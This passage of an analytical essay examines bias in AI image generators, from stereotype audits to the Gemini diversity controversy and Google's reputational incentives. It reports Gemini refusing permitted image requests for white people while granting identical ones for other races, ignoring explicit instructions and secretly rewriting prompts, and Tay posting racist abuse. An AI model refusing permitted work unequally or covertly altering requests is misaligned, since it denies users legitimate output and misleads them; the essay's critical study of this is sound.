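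This is a serious objection to the claim that generators amplify the stereotypes in their data, but it weakens a comparison with the workforce much less. Seshadri and colleagues point out that comparing generated images with training data tests the model, while comparing them with the real world tests the model and the data together. In their engineer example, the share of women in the generated images was 15 points below the share in the training images, but only 6 points below the share among US engineers, which is 16%. A person who types "an engineer" sees few women either way, and probably doesn't care whether the model or the data is responsible.

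Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, used a design that needs no such baseline. They wrote prompts for 210 occupations, varied the wording about income, and collected more than 2,500 portraits from three commercial generators. Wording that suggested a high income consistently produced lighter-skinned faces. The shift was larger for the OpenAI and Google models than for Grok, and adding constraints to the prompts reduced it only modestly.

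That is good evidence that the models link money with light skin, though it doesn't show whether the link is stronger than in real life. GPT-5 mini, a language model, rated the skin tones. It had outperformed two other small models in a test that also included 60 human annotators. If a generator also gives rich people brighter lighting, some of the difference in skin tone could come from the lighting.

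### How the people look and what they do

A generator can include a group and still stereotype it. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that Stable Diffusion drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes, which they call racial homogenization. Users can't avoid the stereotype by asking for a Middle Eastern man, because it is in how the model draws one.

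The differences are subtler for women. Weinmann and colleagues generated 768 portraits of "a man" or "a woman" and measured three features that psychologists have linked to low status. On average, women's faces took up 10% of the picture and men's took up 13%, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. Women also tilted their heads further, by 7.7 degrees against 5.6, a gap of 0.35 standard deviations.

Women also smiled more broadly than men in images from the two generators whose people smiled. People in Midjourney's images almost never smiled, and the men and women tilted their heads about equally. Real portraits show similar differences between men and women, so these generators may well be reproducing patterns in photographs without exaggerating them.

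Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, compared the attractiveness of the faces that 27 generators produced for different groups. Their prompts named an occupation, a sex and a race or nationality but never mentioned looks, and they also used shorter prompts that omitted some of these details. Software trained on human ratings then scored 51,300 faces for attractiveness. On both main scoring systems, faces from prompts for white people scored higher than those for Black or Nigerian people in every generator. The top-ranked group differed between the scoring systems, but the bottom three in each were Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian.

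The scoring software itself favours white faces, but not by enough to explain the result. When Alvero and colleagues scored photographs of real people, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations on one system and 0.38 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for generated faces. A third system, which they trusted less, showed a small gap that disappeared after they adjusted for features such as hair and makeup.

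In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the roles that image generators give people. They asked seven models for pictures of six kinds of emergency, such as a car accident or an apartment fire, and recorded who appeared as the person in danger and as the nearest bystander. When the prompt gave no demographic details, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the bystanders were men. About 5% of the people in danger and about 6% of the bystanders had dark skin.

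Their bias score is the average distance between each group's share and an equal share:

$$B = \frac{|p_1 - 1/k| + |p_2 - 1/k| + \cdots + |p_k - 1/k|}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are their shares. For two genders, 85.67% men is 35.67 points from an even split and the bystanders' 68.96% is 18.96 points from it, so the average is about 27.3. Comparable scenes without an emergency scored 15.5, so danger seems to make the default more male.

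It is hard to say which stereotype this follows. If the models were reproducing the idea that men rescue women, most of the people in danger would be women. Tang and colleagues also specified the bystander's gender or skin tone in some prompts and counted how often that person helped. Men helped in 61.5% of images and women in 55.6%, which fits the stereotype of the male rescuer. But bystanders with dark skin helped slightly more often than those with light skin (66.9% against 62.8%), so these models did not portray dark-skinned bystanders as more passive.

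Asking only for a different expression can also change the race, age and gender of the people shown. When Wei and colleagues added "sad" or "fearful" to a request for a portrait, the people were more often white, middle-aged and male.

### How far to trust the labels and the prompts

Most of these audits use software to classify faces by race or gender. A generated face has no true race or gender, so a label can only be a prediction of what viewers would perceive. That is arguably the right thing to measure for representational harm, since viewers respond to what they see. But some categories are very hard to perceive, and nearly all of these classifiers have only two gender categories.

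Wei and colleagues tested their classifier, FairFace, on photographs of real people and found that it got gender right 97% of the time and race 90%. It did much worse on Latino and Indian faces, so they combined these with Middle Eastern faces in a single category, "Others". In a small test, 19 people had similar trouble. They correctly identified white, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Balestri's figure of 1.5% for Latino people is therefore very unreliable.

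Wei and colleagues also tested FairFace on generated faces, counting its labels as correct if they matched the race and gender in the prompt. This assumes that the faces themselves matched the prompt, but Meta's tool often failed to follow prompts for mixed-race couples.

Measuring skin tone avoids the problem of racial categories but has its own problems. Balestri measured it on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 10 for the darkest, after correcting for the lighting. Gemini's averages for the four prompts ranged from about 4.2 to 5.1, while GPT's stayed near 3.5. Yet DeepFace had labelled almost the same share of both models' people as white. Perhaps DeepFace applies "white" to a wide range of skin tones. Makeup may also contribute to this mismatch, because Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush, and nearly all of Gemini's people were women.

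How much this matters depends on the size of the finding. Even if DeepFace wrongly labelled half of all nonwhite faces as white and never made the opposite mistake, the true share of white people in Balestri's images would still be about 93%. Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace's gender labels against one author's judgement on 50 images, and 48 matched. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be above 10%, but men would still be a clear majority.

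Small differences are less certain. Tang and colleagues had three AI models label what the people in their pictures were doing, and the combined labels agreed with human annotators about 88% of the time. Better labels could noticeably shrink or widen a six-point gap between men and women who help.

The prompts in these audits are easier to criticize than the labels. None of the audits used a sample of real requests, and few people would need a prompt like "an individual, photorealistic". *Exposing Blindspots* describes its own prompts as a "diagnostic stress test", which would also fairly describe the prompts in the other audits.

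Details in a prompt can change the result. Seshadri and colleagues found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. Gupta and Brown tried five phrasings for each occupation and found that the newest version of Stable Diffusion was the most sensitive to the wording. So 96% white or 94% women is not necessarily the share that an average user sees.

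But a detailed prompt can still leave race and gender open, as when someone asks for a nurse comforting an elderly patient beside a window. The prompts about occupations, which are much closer to ordinary use than "an individual" is, also gave skewed results. I think the objection casts much more doubt on particular percentages than on the existence of strong defaults.

### What viewers take from the pictures

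In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) tested whether such pictures change what people think. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men, though men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs in the United States.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each round they saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the generated headshots, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead of headshots, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two groups' changes was a little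 under half a standard deviation ($d = 0.46$), and a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the finding.

That is a moderate effect from a very short exposure, but it may have a less worrying explanation. The participants knew that the headshots were AI pictures of financial managers, and the experimenters then asked them who looked most likely to be one. Some may have used the pictures as information, or guessed what the experimenters expected. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that such updating could be perfectly rational from the participant's point of view. They also don't know how long the effect lasts. If it fades within minutes, its importance depends on how often people see such pictures.

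People may not notice the influence, either. In a separate experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from several algorithms. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though both had influenced them about equally. The task didn't involve race or gender, but the result gives some reason to doubt that viewers will discount a skewed picture.

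Alvero and colleagues tested a higher-stakes decision in a preregistered experiment in which 570 US adults rated applicants for a customer service job. Each group saw some profiles with AI-generated faces, retouched photographs or ordinary photographs, and all groups also rated the same 12 real candidates. Participants who had seen the AI faces put 72.5% of the real candidates through to an interview, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen ordinary photographs. They also rated the real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

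The statistical evidence is fairly weak for the interviews and hireability ($p = 0.037$ and $0.042$) and stronger for trustworthiness ($p = 0.007$). Alvero and colleagues also chose AI faces that earlier raters had found unusually attractive, averaging 5.75 out of 7 against 2.99 for the real faces, so ordinary AI faces might have a smaller effect. The experiment supports the idea that generated faces can affect how people judge others, but its results are for real candidates as a whole, so it doesn't show that candidates of one race or gender suffer more.

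In a preregistered survey experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues found that seeing inclusive AI-generated faces reduced people's racial and gender biases. If that result holds up, the influence that Glickman and Sharot measured can also work in the opposite direction. Developers would then have a reason to vary the people in generated images even where the default output matches the makeup of the workforce.

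## The case that diversity tuning falsifies images

Some of Gemini's harshest critics did not object to varying the people in pictures of invented doctors or firefighters. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, wanted Google to consider removing its chief executive over the affair, but could understand the wish for variety in "theoretical scenarios". He objected that many of Gemini's pictures were about real history. John L., whose posts helped start the backlash, supported diverse representation but thought Google had pursued it without any nuance, according to Engadget.

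Others took the pictures as evidence of the company's politics. In *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (The New York Times, 2024), the columnist Ross Douthat wrote that "woke A.I." was a technical description of the product, not an insult. The label covers four complaints, and each would require a different response from developers.

### Telling the truth about the past

In June 2024 the Republican senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance wrote to Sundar Pichai about Gemini's images of diverse Founding Fathers and popes. They said that Google's systems should, at a minimum, "accurately represent observable, irrefutable and objective facts" (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). Thompson quoted the passage in George Orwell's *1984* where the Party has repainted every picture, and accused Google of inventing new realities because it feared bad press.

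To satisfy this argument, a developer has to recognize when a prompt refers to a real time and place, and then match the people to the historical record, which is called demographic factuality. This is easy enough for "a US senator from the 1800s" but much harder for a sailor in Nelson's navy. Historians know that some of the crew were Black, so an accurate picture isn't always all-white, but a single portrait still has to show one man.

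In Google's partial defence, Raghavan called Gemini a creativity and productivity tool that would sometimes be unreliable, and recommended Google Search to people who wanted facts. This is partly right, since any image generator has to invent the faces and furniture in a picture of the constitutional convention. But those inventions are more or less random, while Gemini's errors about race mostly went in one direction and came from Google's own tuning. The absurd pictures may also have been the least misleading, since few adults would believe in a Black soldier of the Wehrmacht, but a schoolchild could easily believe in a Native American woman in the Senate of 1850.

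The senators wanted AI that "accurately reflects the real world", a standard that may be broader than they intended. A model that shows most hair stylists as men also fails to meet it, so anyone who applies the standard consistently has to object to many stereotyped defaults too. In its strictest form, the standard would also prevent a novelist from getting an image of a Black Viking on request.

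### Doing what the user asked

The novelist's case is better supported by the argument that a generator should follow instructions, whether or not the result is historical. Many people who make this argument use generators for work and have no interest in the past. Popular AI describes a user who was making storyboards with DALL·E in July 2022 and found that a character's ethnicity changed from one image to the next. To prevent this, the user planned to add ethnicity and gender to a prompt-writing tool. The developer who had requested a girl named Kate cooking with friends asked whether ethnicity could be left unspecified.

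Gemini could fail to follow even explicit instructions. *Google Gemini's diversity debacle is the weirdest AI incident yet* (John, 2024) reproduced a post complaining that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge white people.

A developer who accepts this argument must follow any race or gender stated in the prompt and keep it the same across a series of pictures. Google accepted the argument in principle, as its example of the white veterinarian shows. The rule applies whatever the reason for a failure, so Meta's tool also broke it when prompted for mixed-race couples, although a diversity intervention was probably not the cause.

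The difficulty arises when the user doesn't specify race. If someone types "a mechanic" and the developer adds no instruction about race, the user gets the model's default. That may be what the user wanted, but no one can tell from the prompt. The storyboard is a stronger case, because anyone drawing a sequence plainly wants the same character throughout, even without stating an ethnicity.

Rewriting prompts can also reduce users' control in ways unrelated to race. Popular AI cites research, summarized by Microsoft Research in 2024, with 1,891 participants and more than 18,000 prompts. Participants trying to reproduce a target image did better with DALL·E 3 than with DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting cut that advantage by 58%. That figure reflects rewriting in general, including every kind of added detail, so it doesn't show the effect of diversity instructions specifically.

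### Changing the prompt in secret

Suppose a user types "an auto mechanic", a hidden model inserts the word "Asian", and the picture is exactly what the user wanted. Nobody has falsified history or disobeyed an instruction, but the user wrongly believes that the image model was given only those three words. Thompson had a broader worry about this kind of influence. He thought that years of dominance in search had led Google to believe it was obliged to tell users what they should believe.

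Users can't easily tell why an image is wrong because, as Popular AI points out, neither the image nor the chatbot's explanation of it is enough to show the cause. A wrong face might come from a rewritten prompt or from the image model's own associations.

On this argument, developers should disclose how they change prompts. A developer could keep varying the race and gender of the mechanics in its images as long as it displayed the rewritten prompt and, ideally, let the user edit it or turn the rewriting off. OpenAI's "revised_prompt" field shows the rewritten prompt to programmers, who are a small share of the people making pictures. The three senators asked Google for a looser form of disclosure, a simple statement of what its models can and can't do.

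"Deceive" is a strong word for what the companies did. OpenAI announced in 2022 that it was varying the people in DALL·E 2's images, and Gemini's text described its nineteenth-century senators as "diverse". OpenAI and Google were fairly open about the aim but vague about when and how they altered images to achieve it. Prompt rewriting also adds lighting and clothes to pictures, and hardly anyone calls that deception. Race is different mainly because the developer chooses it for a social purpose that the user may not share, so the user has more reason to want to know. Disclosure alone would not satisfy the other critics, because an inaccurate picture of a German soldier of 1943 would be just as inaccurate with the rewritten prompt printed underneath.

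### Refusing for one race what is granted for another

Douthat's column mentions users whose requests for images of white people Gemini refused, though it accepted requests for other races. The clearest example is a request for a glamour shot of a couple, in which the user changed only the word for the couple's race. If Gemini drew the Chinese couple but not the white one, the rest of the request can't have been the problem. Critics call this discrimination in the ordinary sense, because the same request got a different answer depending on race.

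This argument is the simplest of the four to test. A developer can run prompts that differ only in the word for race and compare the refusal rates. A developer could even pass the test by refusing every prompt, which would be equal treatment but useless to users. The argument has no bearing on who should appear when a user requests "a doctor".

If requests for all-white groups come more often from people making racist propaganda, that might justify care with some prompts, but it is a poor reason to refuse a couple's portrait. Google did not use this argument to defend Gemini's unequal refusals. Raghavan wrote that the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of any particular group.

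Ryan Carrier, chief executive of the AI certification body ForHumanity, extended the charge from refusals to diversity tuning. In Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024), he compared Gemini's likely diversity filter to "affirmative action for images" and suggested that it could be illegal. This is a much larger claim, and the comparison is loose because affirmative action affects who gets a scarce place, while no applicant loses anything when a generator draws a Black mechanic. A critic can answer that leaving white people out of pictures harms them as a group. That may well be right, but it relies on representational harm, an idea that fairness researchers also use against stereotyped defaults.

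### Ideology or a blunt instruction

Both sides agree that Google deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people. They disagree about whether staff knew the tuning produced false pictures. One explanation is that they knew and released it anyway because diversity mattered more to them, and the other is that they failed to foresee the problem. The statistician Nate Silver wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed", and that Google should have foreseen a case as basic as a request for Vikings. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, thought the instruction was reasonable for a global audience and that Google most likely didn't anticipate how it would affect pictures of historical figures.

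In a small test, a Tom's Guide reporter tried prompts about people in medieval England in ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, and got historically accurate pictures. The fault therefore probably lay in what Gemini added, not in the image model. That fits Silver's account and Wong's equally well, because Gemini could have added either a careless instruction or a zealous one.

Google's leaders all described the problem as a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the variety a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024). In Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google's Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024), he also attributed the trouble to the nuances of advanced AI. That explanation is weak, because the same image model seems to have depicted medieval England correctly when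 used without Gemini. Hassabis expected the feature back within a few weeks, but it took six months. The fault may have gone beyond one bad instruction, or Google may have become more careful.

Sergey Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing. He also conceded that Google still didn't know why its model "leans left in many cases" and said the company hadn't intended it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*). Critics often quote this concession. Brin added that any text model, including ChatGPT and Grok, would give some answers that feel far left if people tested it deeply enough.

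These statements are good evidence that Google had tuned for variety, since the company had little to gain by admitting it. They are weaker evidence about motive, because admitting carelessness is less embarrassing than admitting bias. The remark by Brin, a co-founder, suggests that he knew of no political instruction, but he might not have known what a team several levels below him had written.

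The pictures support Google on one point. Even people who put diversity above everything else would have had no reason to want Black men in Nazi uniforms, so that picture was almost certainly an accident. The diverse Founding Fathers are a less clear case, because a sympathetic tester might have seen them and not considered them a bug.

Gemini's written answers are probably the best evidence for a political slant. Block and Reingold (see below) and Douthat both give pairs of questions that should have received similar treatment. Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family, and it called comparing Elon Musk with Hitler complex but comparing Barack Obama with Hitler inappropriate. General caution should have affected both answers in each pair. Thompson at first accused Google of timidity but changed that diagnosis after seeing answers like these. But these examples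 are selected screenshots, and a model can pick up a slant from its training data or from the people who rate its answers without anyone deciding on it. The examples are also text, so they are only indirect evidence about the images.

### What the insiders said

*Google's Culture of Fear*, for which Solana interviewed unnamed employees shortly after the pause, gives the most detailed account of how Gemini handled requests for pictures. In this account, Gemini passed each request to a smaller language model that rewrote it for diversity. Google had trained this model on examples written by a third model, which worked from a "preamble" several pages long. "Show me an auto mechanic" would become descriptions of an Asian mechanic laughing, an African American woman with a wrench, and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image model then checked the prompts against the safety rules, drew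 the pictures, and checked those too.

If that is accurate, it could explain how the error spread. A small model trained mostly on everyday examples like the mechanic might well learn to vary everyone's race and gender, including a medieval king's. The developers would then have sought diversity deliberately but implemented it badly.

Solana's other claims do more to support the charge of ideology. People close to the project said the team was warned about "overdiversification" before launch, and one said that "we" spent probably half of "our engineering hours" on diversity. If the team was warned, Google's problem was not only a lack of testing, because somebody had already found the fault. But the article does not print the warning or the preamble, so readers cannot tell whether the warning covered false history or a different fault, such as too much variety among mechanics. It is also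 unclear whose hours the speaker was counting.

Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity programmes, but still concludes that they are a symptom of larger problems. The employees said that teams at the company rarely talked to one another and that nobody was in charge. They also said that the Gemini team saw the Nazi pictures as the real failure, because those pictures were offensive to people of colour, and didn't see the absence of white people from historical images in the same way. This claim is secondhand, but if true it is some of the stronger evidence of a blind spot.

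For *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed former employees who blamed a culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) above excellence. They said engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes. The best-known of them, Shaun Maguire, worked for Google's investment arm and left in 2019, more than four years before Gemini could generate images of people. The investment arm called his claims about its hiring baseless. David Kiferbaum, another of the former employees, was a business manager who left in 2023. Both can describe what working at Google felt like to them, but neither was in a position to see why the Gemini team made its choices.

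A former senior employee gave nearly the opposite account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. After ChatGPT appeared, this person said, Google stopped caring about fairness and took shortcuts to catch up. Reviewers had judged the chatbot unsafe to release, and a director allegedly edited their answers before passing them to superiors. The director defended the decision by saying the product was only a preview. Staff won promotion by launching things, and product teams could refuse reviewers' requests for tests. Google replied that these were old claims from a single person and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

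Much of this seems to concern the chatbot's first release as Bard, so it may not describe the image feature. It is also hard to reconcile with Solana's report of half the engineering hours. Both could be true if Google had cut back on careful review and relied on an elaborate rewriting system instead, as a company in a hurry might do regardless of its politics.

Google also had a practical reason to intervene. According to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which draws on Wired's reporting, early prototypes of Gemini's image generator produced racial stereotypes. Engineers who had seen those pictures could have wanted a correction without any ideological motive, though this doesn't explain why the correction was so crude.

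A middle position is that politics affected the testing more than the design. The American Mind's *Are we ready to live in our new digital environment?* argues that someone at such a large company must have noticed the problem before the release, and asks why Google had a culture that rewarded silence. It quotes the investor Sriram Krishnan, who had worked in organizations with an implicit progressive leaning and could see why speaking up would have been hard. Most of Solana's sources used the phrase "culture of fear". An employee who noticed that Gemini drew too few white people might well have hesitated to report it as a bug. But Solana also reports that someone did warn the team.

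The evidence better supports poor engineering as the explanation for the false historical pictures, because the errors extended to Nazi soldiers, and Adobe's and Meta's generators made similar ones. Shared political assumptions may have made the fault harder to notice or report. The stronger charge, that staff knew the history was wrong and preferred it that way, relies on unnamed sources and an unpublished warning.

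### What Congress has asked

Lummis, Lee and Vance asked Google whether it knew about these problems before release and, if so, why it went ahead. They also asked whether it would commit to putting factual accuracy above ideological viewpoints in future training. Raghavan had explained what went wrong in a post a little over three months earlier, but he did not say who knew about the problems before release.

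The House Judiciary Committee has more power to find out, because it can demand documents. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, had been investigating Alphabet, Google's parent company, since early 2023. Goba (2025), in *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent*, reported a new subpoena on 6 March 2025 for communications from or about the executive branch. A week later, according to the committee's list, Jordan wrote to AI companies. Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* names 16 of them, including Adobe, Meta and OpenAI.

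These requests were about whether the Biden administration had pressed companies to censor. Government pressure is a different explanation from staff ideology, and a document could support one without the other. For example, an email from an official asking Google to reduce bias would show pressure, but it wouldn't show that anyone had asked for images of a Black pope.

Alphabet said it had given the committee testimony and more than 40 sets of documents, according to PPC Land's *Google reverses censorship policies after congressional probe*. The result Jordan announced in September 2025 concerned YouTube, which promised not to use outside fact-checkers to censor speech. His announcement did not settle why Gemini drew the pictures it did. The documents most likely to explain that are the preamble, the pre-launch test results and the warning Solana describes.

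### Whether an untouched model is neutral

Defenders of diversity tuning reply that leaving a model alone is also a choice. People decided which training pictures to collect and which to remove, and OpenAI's filter for violent and sexual images led one of its early models to draw almost all CEOs as men. A former researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, told Block and Reingold that a model reflects a "series of decisions that humans have made". The researcher was criticizing Gemini, but the remark applies equally to a model that draws nearly everyone as white.

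Critics answer that inheriting a skew from training data is different from adding one. Nobody at OpenAI set out to remove women from pictures of executives, whereas Google meant to change who appeared in Gemini's images. People usually blame an intended effect more than a side effect, and an added rule is easier to remove than a pattern spread across hundreds of millions of captions.

The distinction gets weaker once a developer knows about the skew. After Google had seen stereotypes in its prototypes, releasing them unchanged would also have been a decision. The distinction also matters little to someone who asks for an engineer and sees only men. The critics have a stronger case on historical prompts than on prompts like "an auto mechanic", which have no single correct answer. On historical prompts, the uncorrected model seems to have been more accurate than the corrected one, at least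 in the one test by Tom's Guide.

Thompson argued that Google and OpenAI may give their models whatever viewpoint they like, neutral or not, as long as people can choose among alternatives, including open-source models. This would help users who object to hidden rewriting, since they could run a model with no system prompt, though they would still get that model's defaults.

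## The case that companies are protecting their reputations

A company with no political aims could still put a lot of effort into the race and gender of the people in its generated images, because one bad picture can embarrass it within hours. On this third view, developers work hardest on the errors that look bad in public, which aren't always the ones that hurt people most.

This view can explain mistakes in both directions. Albergotti (2024) pointed out in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* that most companies in the business build safeguards against bias and have watched others get into trouble without them. OpenAI's generators, for example, had drawn complaints for showing mostly white people in professional roles. A developer anxious to avoid that complaint might push hard for racial variety and not think to test prompts where it would be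 inaccurate, such as one about Vikings.

### How one picture becomes the company's problem

The argument begins with how easily people can make and share offensive pictures. A user can get one in seconds by typing a prompt, without hacking anything or knowing how the model works. Other people understand the picture at a glance and can share it with one click. The post usually names the product, so readers can easily tell which company is responsible.

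Many other harms lack at least one of these features. A security flaw in an AI system may need a specialist to explain it. A gradual loss of trust in news photographs has no specific date or single culprit. Fraud does obvious damage, but the victim of a scam message may never learn that a chatbot wrote it, or which chatbot it was.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this difference. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, and 3,828 of them involved malicious use, which includes fraud and disinformation. They could not link 1,706 of the malicious-use incidents, nearly half, to any named organization that had supplied or used the AI system.

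A popular generator also makes so many pictures that even a tiny error rate yields a steady supply of bad ones. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose a generator makes ten million images a day and one in 10,000 is offensive, which comes to 1,000 offensive images a day. Most of them never leave the user's screen, but one in 10,000 of the offensive images ends up in the news. The chance of at least one news story is

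$$P = 1-(1-q)^{Npt}$$

where $N$ is the number of images per day, $p$ is the error rate, $t$ is the number of days and $q$ is the chance that an offensive image makes the news. With these figures the chance is about 9.5% on any one day and 95% over 30 days. If the developer makes the model ten times better, so that only one image in 100,000 is offensive, the 30-day chance falls to 26%. Over a year it is still 97%.

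The formula treats bad images as independent events, which is probably optimistic. Once somebody posts a prompt that fails, many other people try it and look for similar ones, as they did with Gemini in February 2024. The company's reputation then depends less on the average error rate than on whether any easily guessed prompt fails.

### Why switching a feature off can be the cheapest response

A careful repair takes time because engineers have to find the prompts that trigger a fault and then check that the repair hasn't caused a new one, while blocking the feature works the same day. The developer has to weigh the value of keeping the feature available during the repair against the expected harm from more bad publicity.

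The figures here are also invented. The generator above would produce about one news story every ten days. If each story costs the company $5 million in lost business and staff time, that averages $500,000 a day. If drawing people brings in $200,000 a day, the company saves $300,000 a day by switching the feature off until the repair is ready. Users also lose out, such as a teacher who wanted a picture for tomorrow's lesson, but very little of that loss appears in the company's accounts.

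By the same calculation, a company would keep a feature that earns a lot. If a feature earns $2 million a day, withdrawing it would cost more than the scandals. So if the argument is right, companies will mostly withdraw features that are new, free or marginal to the business. Gemini's image generator was free and three weeks old when Google paused its images of people.

Companies do often act to protect their reputations. *RealHarm* (2025) reviewed reported failures of applications built on language models and found damage to the operator's reputation in almost 90% of them. In roughly a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and the operator frequently took the system offline. The 90% figure is partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because they could only study failures that had become public, and embarrassing failures are much more likely to become public than dull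 ones.

### Google Photos and the word "gorilla"

The best-known early case involved a program that labels photographs rather than one that generates images. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in Brooklyn, found that Google's new Photos app had grouped pictures of Alciné and a friend under the heading "Gorillas", and posted a screenshot on Twitter. Alciné said in a press report reproduced by Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015) that a public post seemed likely to get a much quicker fix than a private complaint.

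A senior Google engineer replied within about two hours and asked for permission to examine the account's data, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. A couple of hours later, the engineer wrote that a fix was on the way. Google first removed the label "gorilla" and the ability to search for it, and described this as temporary.

The magazine Wired tested Google Photos in 2018. Google confirmed to Wired that it had blocked "gorilla" since the incident and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to a copy of Wired's report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The app still couldn't find gorillas in May 2023, eight years after the original complaint, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The OECD's *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address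 Racial Bias* (2023) recorded that Apple had also disabled gorilla recognition in its photo app.

Google's quick response fits the incentive argument, but the label was a grave racist insult, and a company that cared only about its Black users would have removed it just as fast.

The length of the block is more informative, because a company protecting its name has almost no reason to lift it. Users lose a little convenience when searching for their zoo photographs, while a single repeat of the error would bring back the same headline. The block can also be defended on users' behalf, since many people would gladly give up a label for apes to rule out that insult. But it did not make the app better at recognizing Black people. In Wired's test, a search for "African american" returned only a picture of grazing antelope, and searches such as "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs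 of people of any race. Google may have avoided racial labels on purpose. Even so, it had removed the error that caused the scandal and left Black users with searches that worked badly.

### Tay

Events moved even faster with Tay, Microsoft's experimental chatbot. The company's research arm and its Bing search unit launched Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016, according to *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Tay was soon posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter, and Microsoft took it offline. By Friday, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, had published an apology.

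Tay meets every condition in the argument. Its messages were public, anyone could understand them, and they came from a Microsoft account. The chatbot was a research project, so Microsoft gave up very little by withdrawing it. But protecting the brand wasn't the only reason to withdraw a chatbot that was posting racist abuse where its targets could read it. Tay and Google Photos both show that companies act quickly when a racist error becomes public, but neither case shows whether they acted mainly to protect the people insulted or themselves.

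### What Google's executives told staff in 2022

Google executives explained their caution at a company meeting in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employees asked whether Google was losing its lead to less cautious rivals. Jeff Dean, who ran the AI division, answered that Google had much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022). Gizmodo summarized the worry as a fear that people might lose trust in Google's other products if its chatbot made bad mistakes.

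This is stronger evidence than a fast apology because the executives gave reputation as a reason for holding a product back before anything had gone wrong. It also suggests why a large company might behave differently from a new one. A startup with one product risks only that product's reputation, but Google also risked Search's. However, the remarks were about chatbots in general and don't show that Google feared racist output more than false answers.

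Fear of embarrassment did not hold Google back for long. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, two months later. By early 2024, according to Fortune, investors were pressing companies like Google to release AI products fast, and OpenAI had just impressed many people with Sora, a model that generates video. Any explanation based on incentives has to include this pressure, because a company that adds safeguards to avoid a scandal may still skimp on testing them if it fears falling behind. That combination could produce something like Gemini, with strong tuning for variety and too few checks on historical prompts.

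### What the Gemini failure cost Alphabet

After Google paused Gemini's images of people on Thursday 22 February 2024, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell 5.4% within a week. According to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, this cut the company's market value from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion. Much of the fall came the following Monday. Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal* put that day's loss at $70 billion, while Nairametrics (2024) put it at $90 billion, perhaps because the two outlets checked the price at different times.

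A share price can fall after a scandal for unrelated reasons. Economists try to separate these with an event study, which estimates how a share normally moves with the market and treats the remainder as the effect of the news. In a common version, the remainder for day $t$, called the abnormal return, is

$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

where $R_t$ is the return on the share and $R_{m,t}$ is the return on the market. The researcher estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from an earlier period without such news, then adds up the abnormal returns for the days around the event.

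General market weakness explains very little of Alphabet's loss, according to a rough estimate from figures Fox Business reported. Over the same days, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.3%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, fell 0.6%. If Alphabet normally moves one for one with the Nasdaq, 4.8 percentage points of its fall, or about $86 billion, remain unexplained. Using the S&P 500 instead, the figure is 5.1 points, or about $92 billion.

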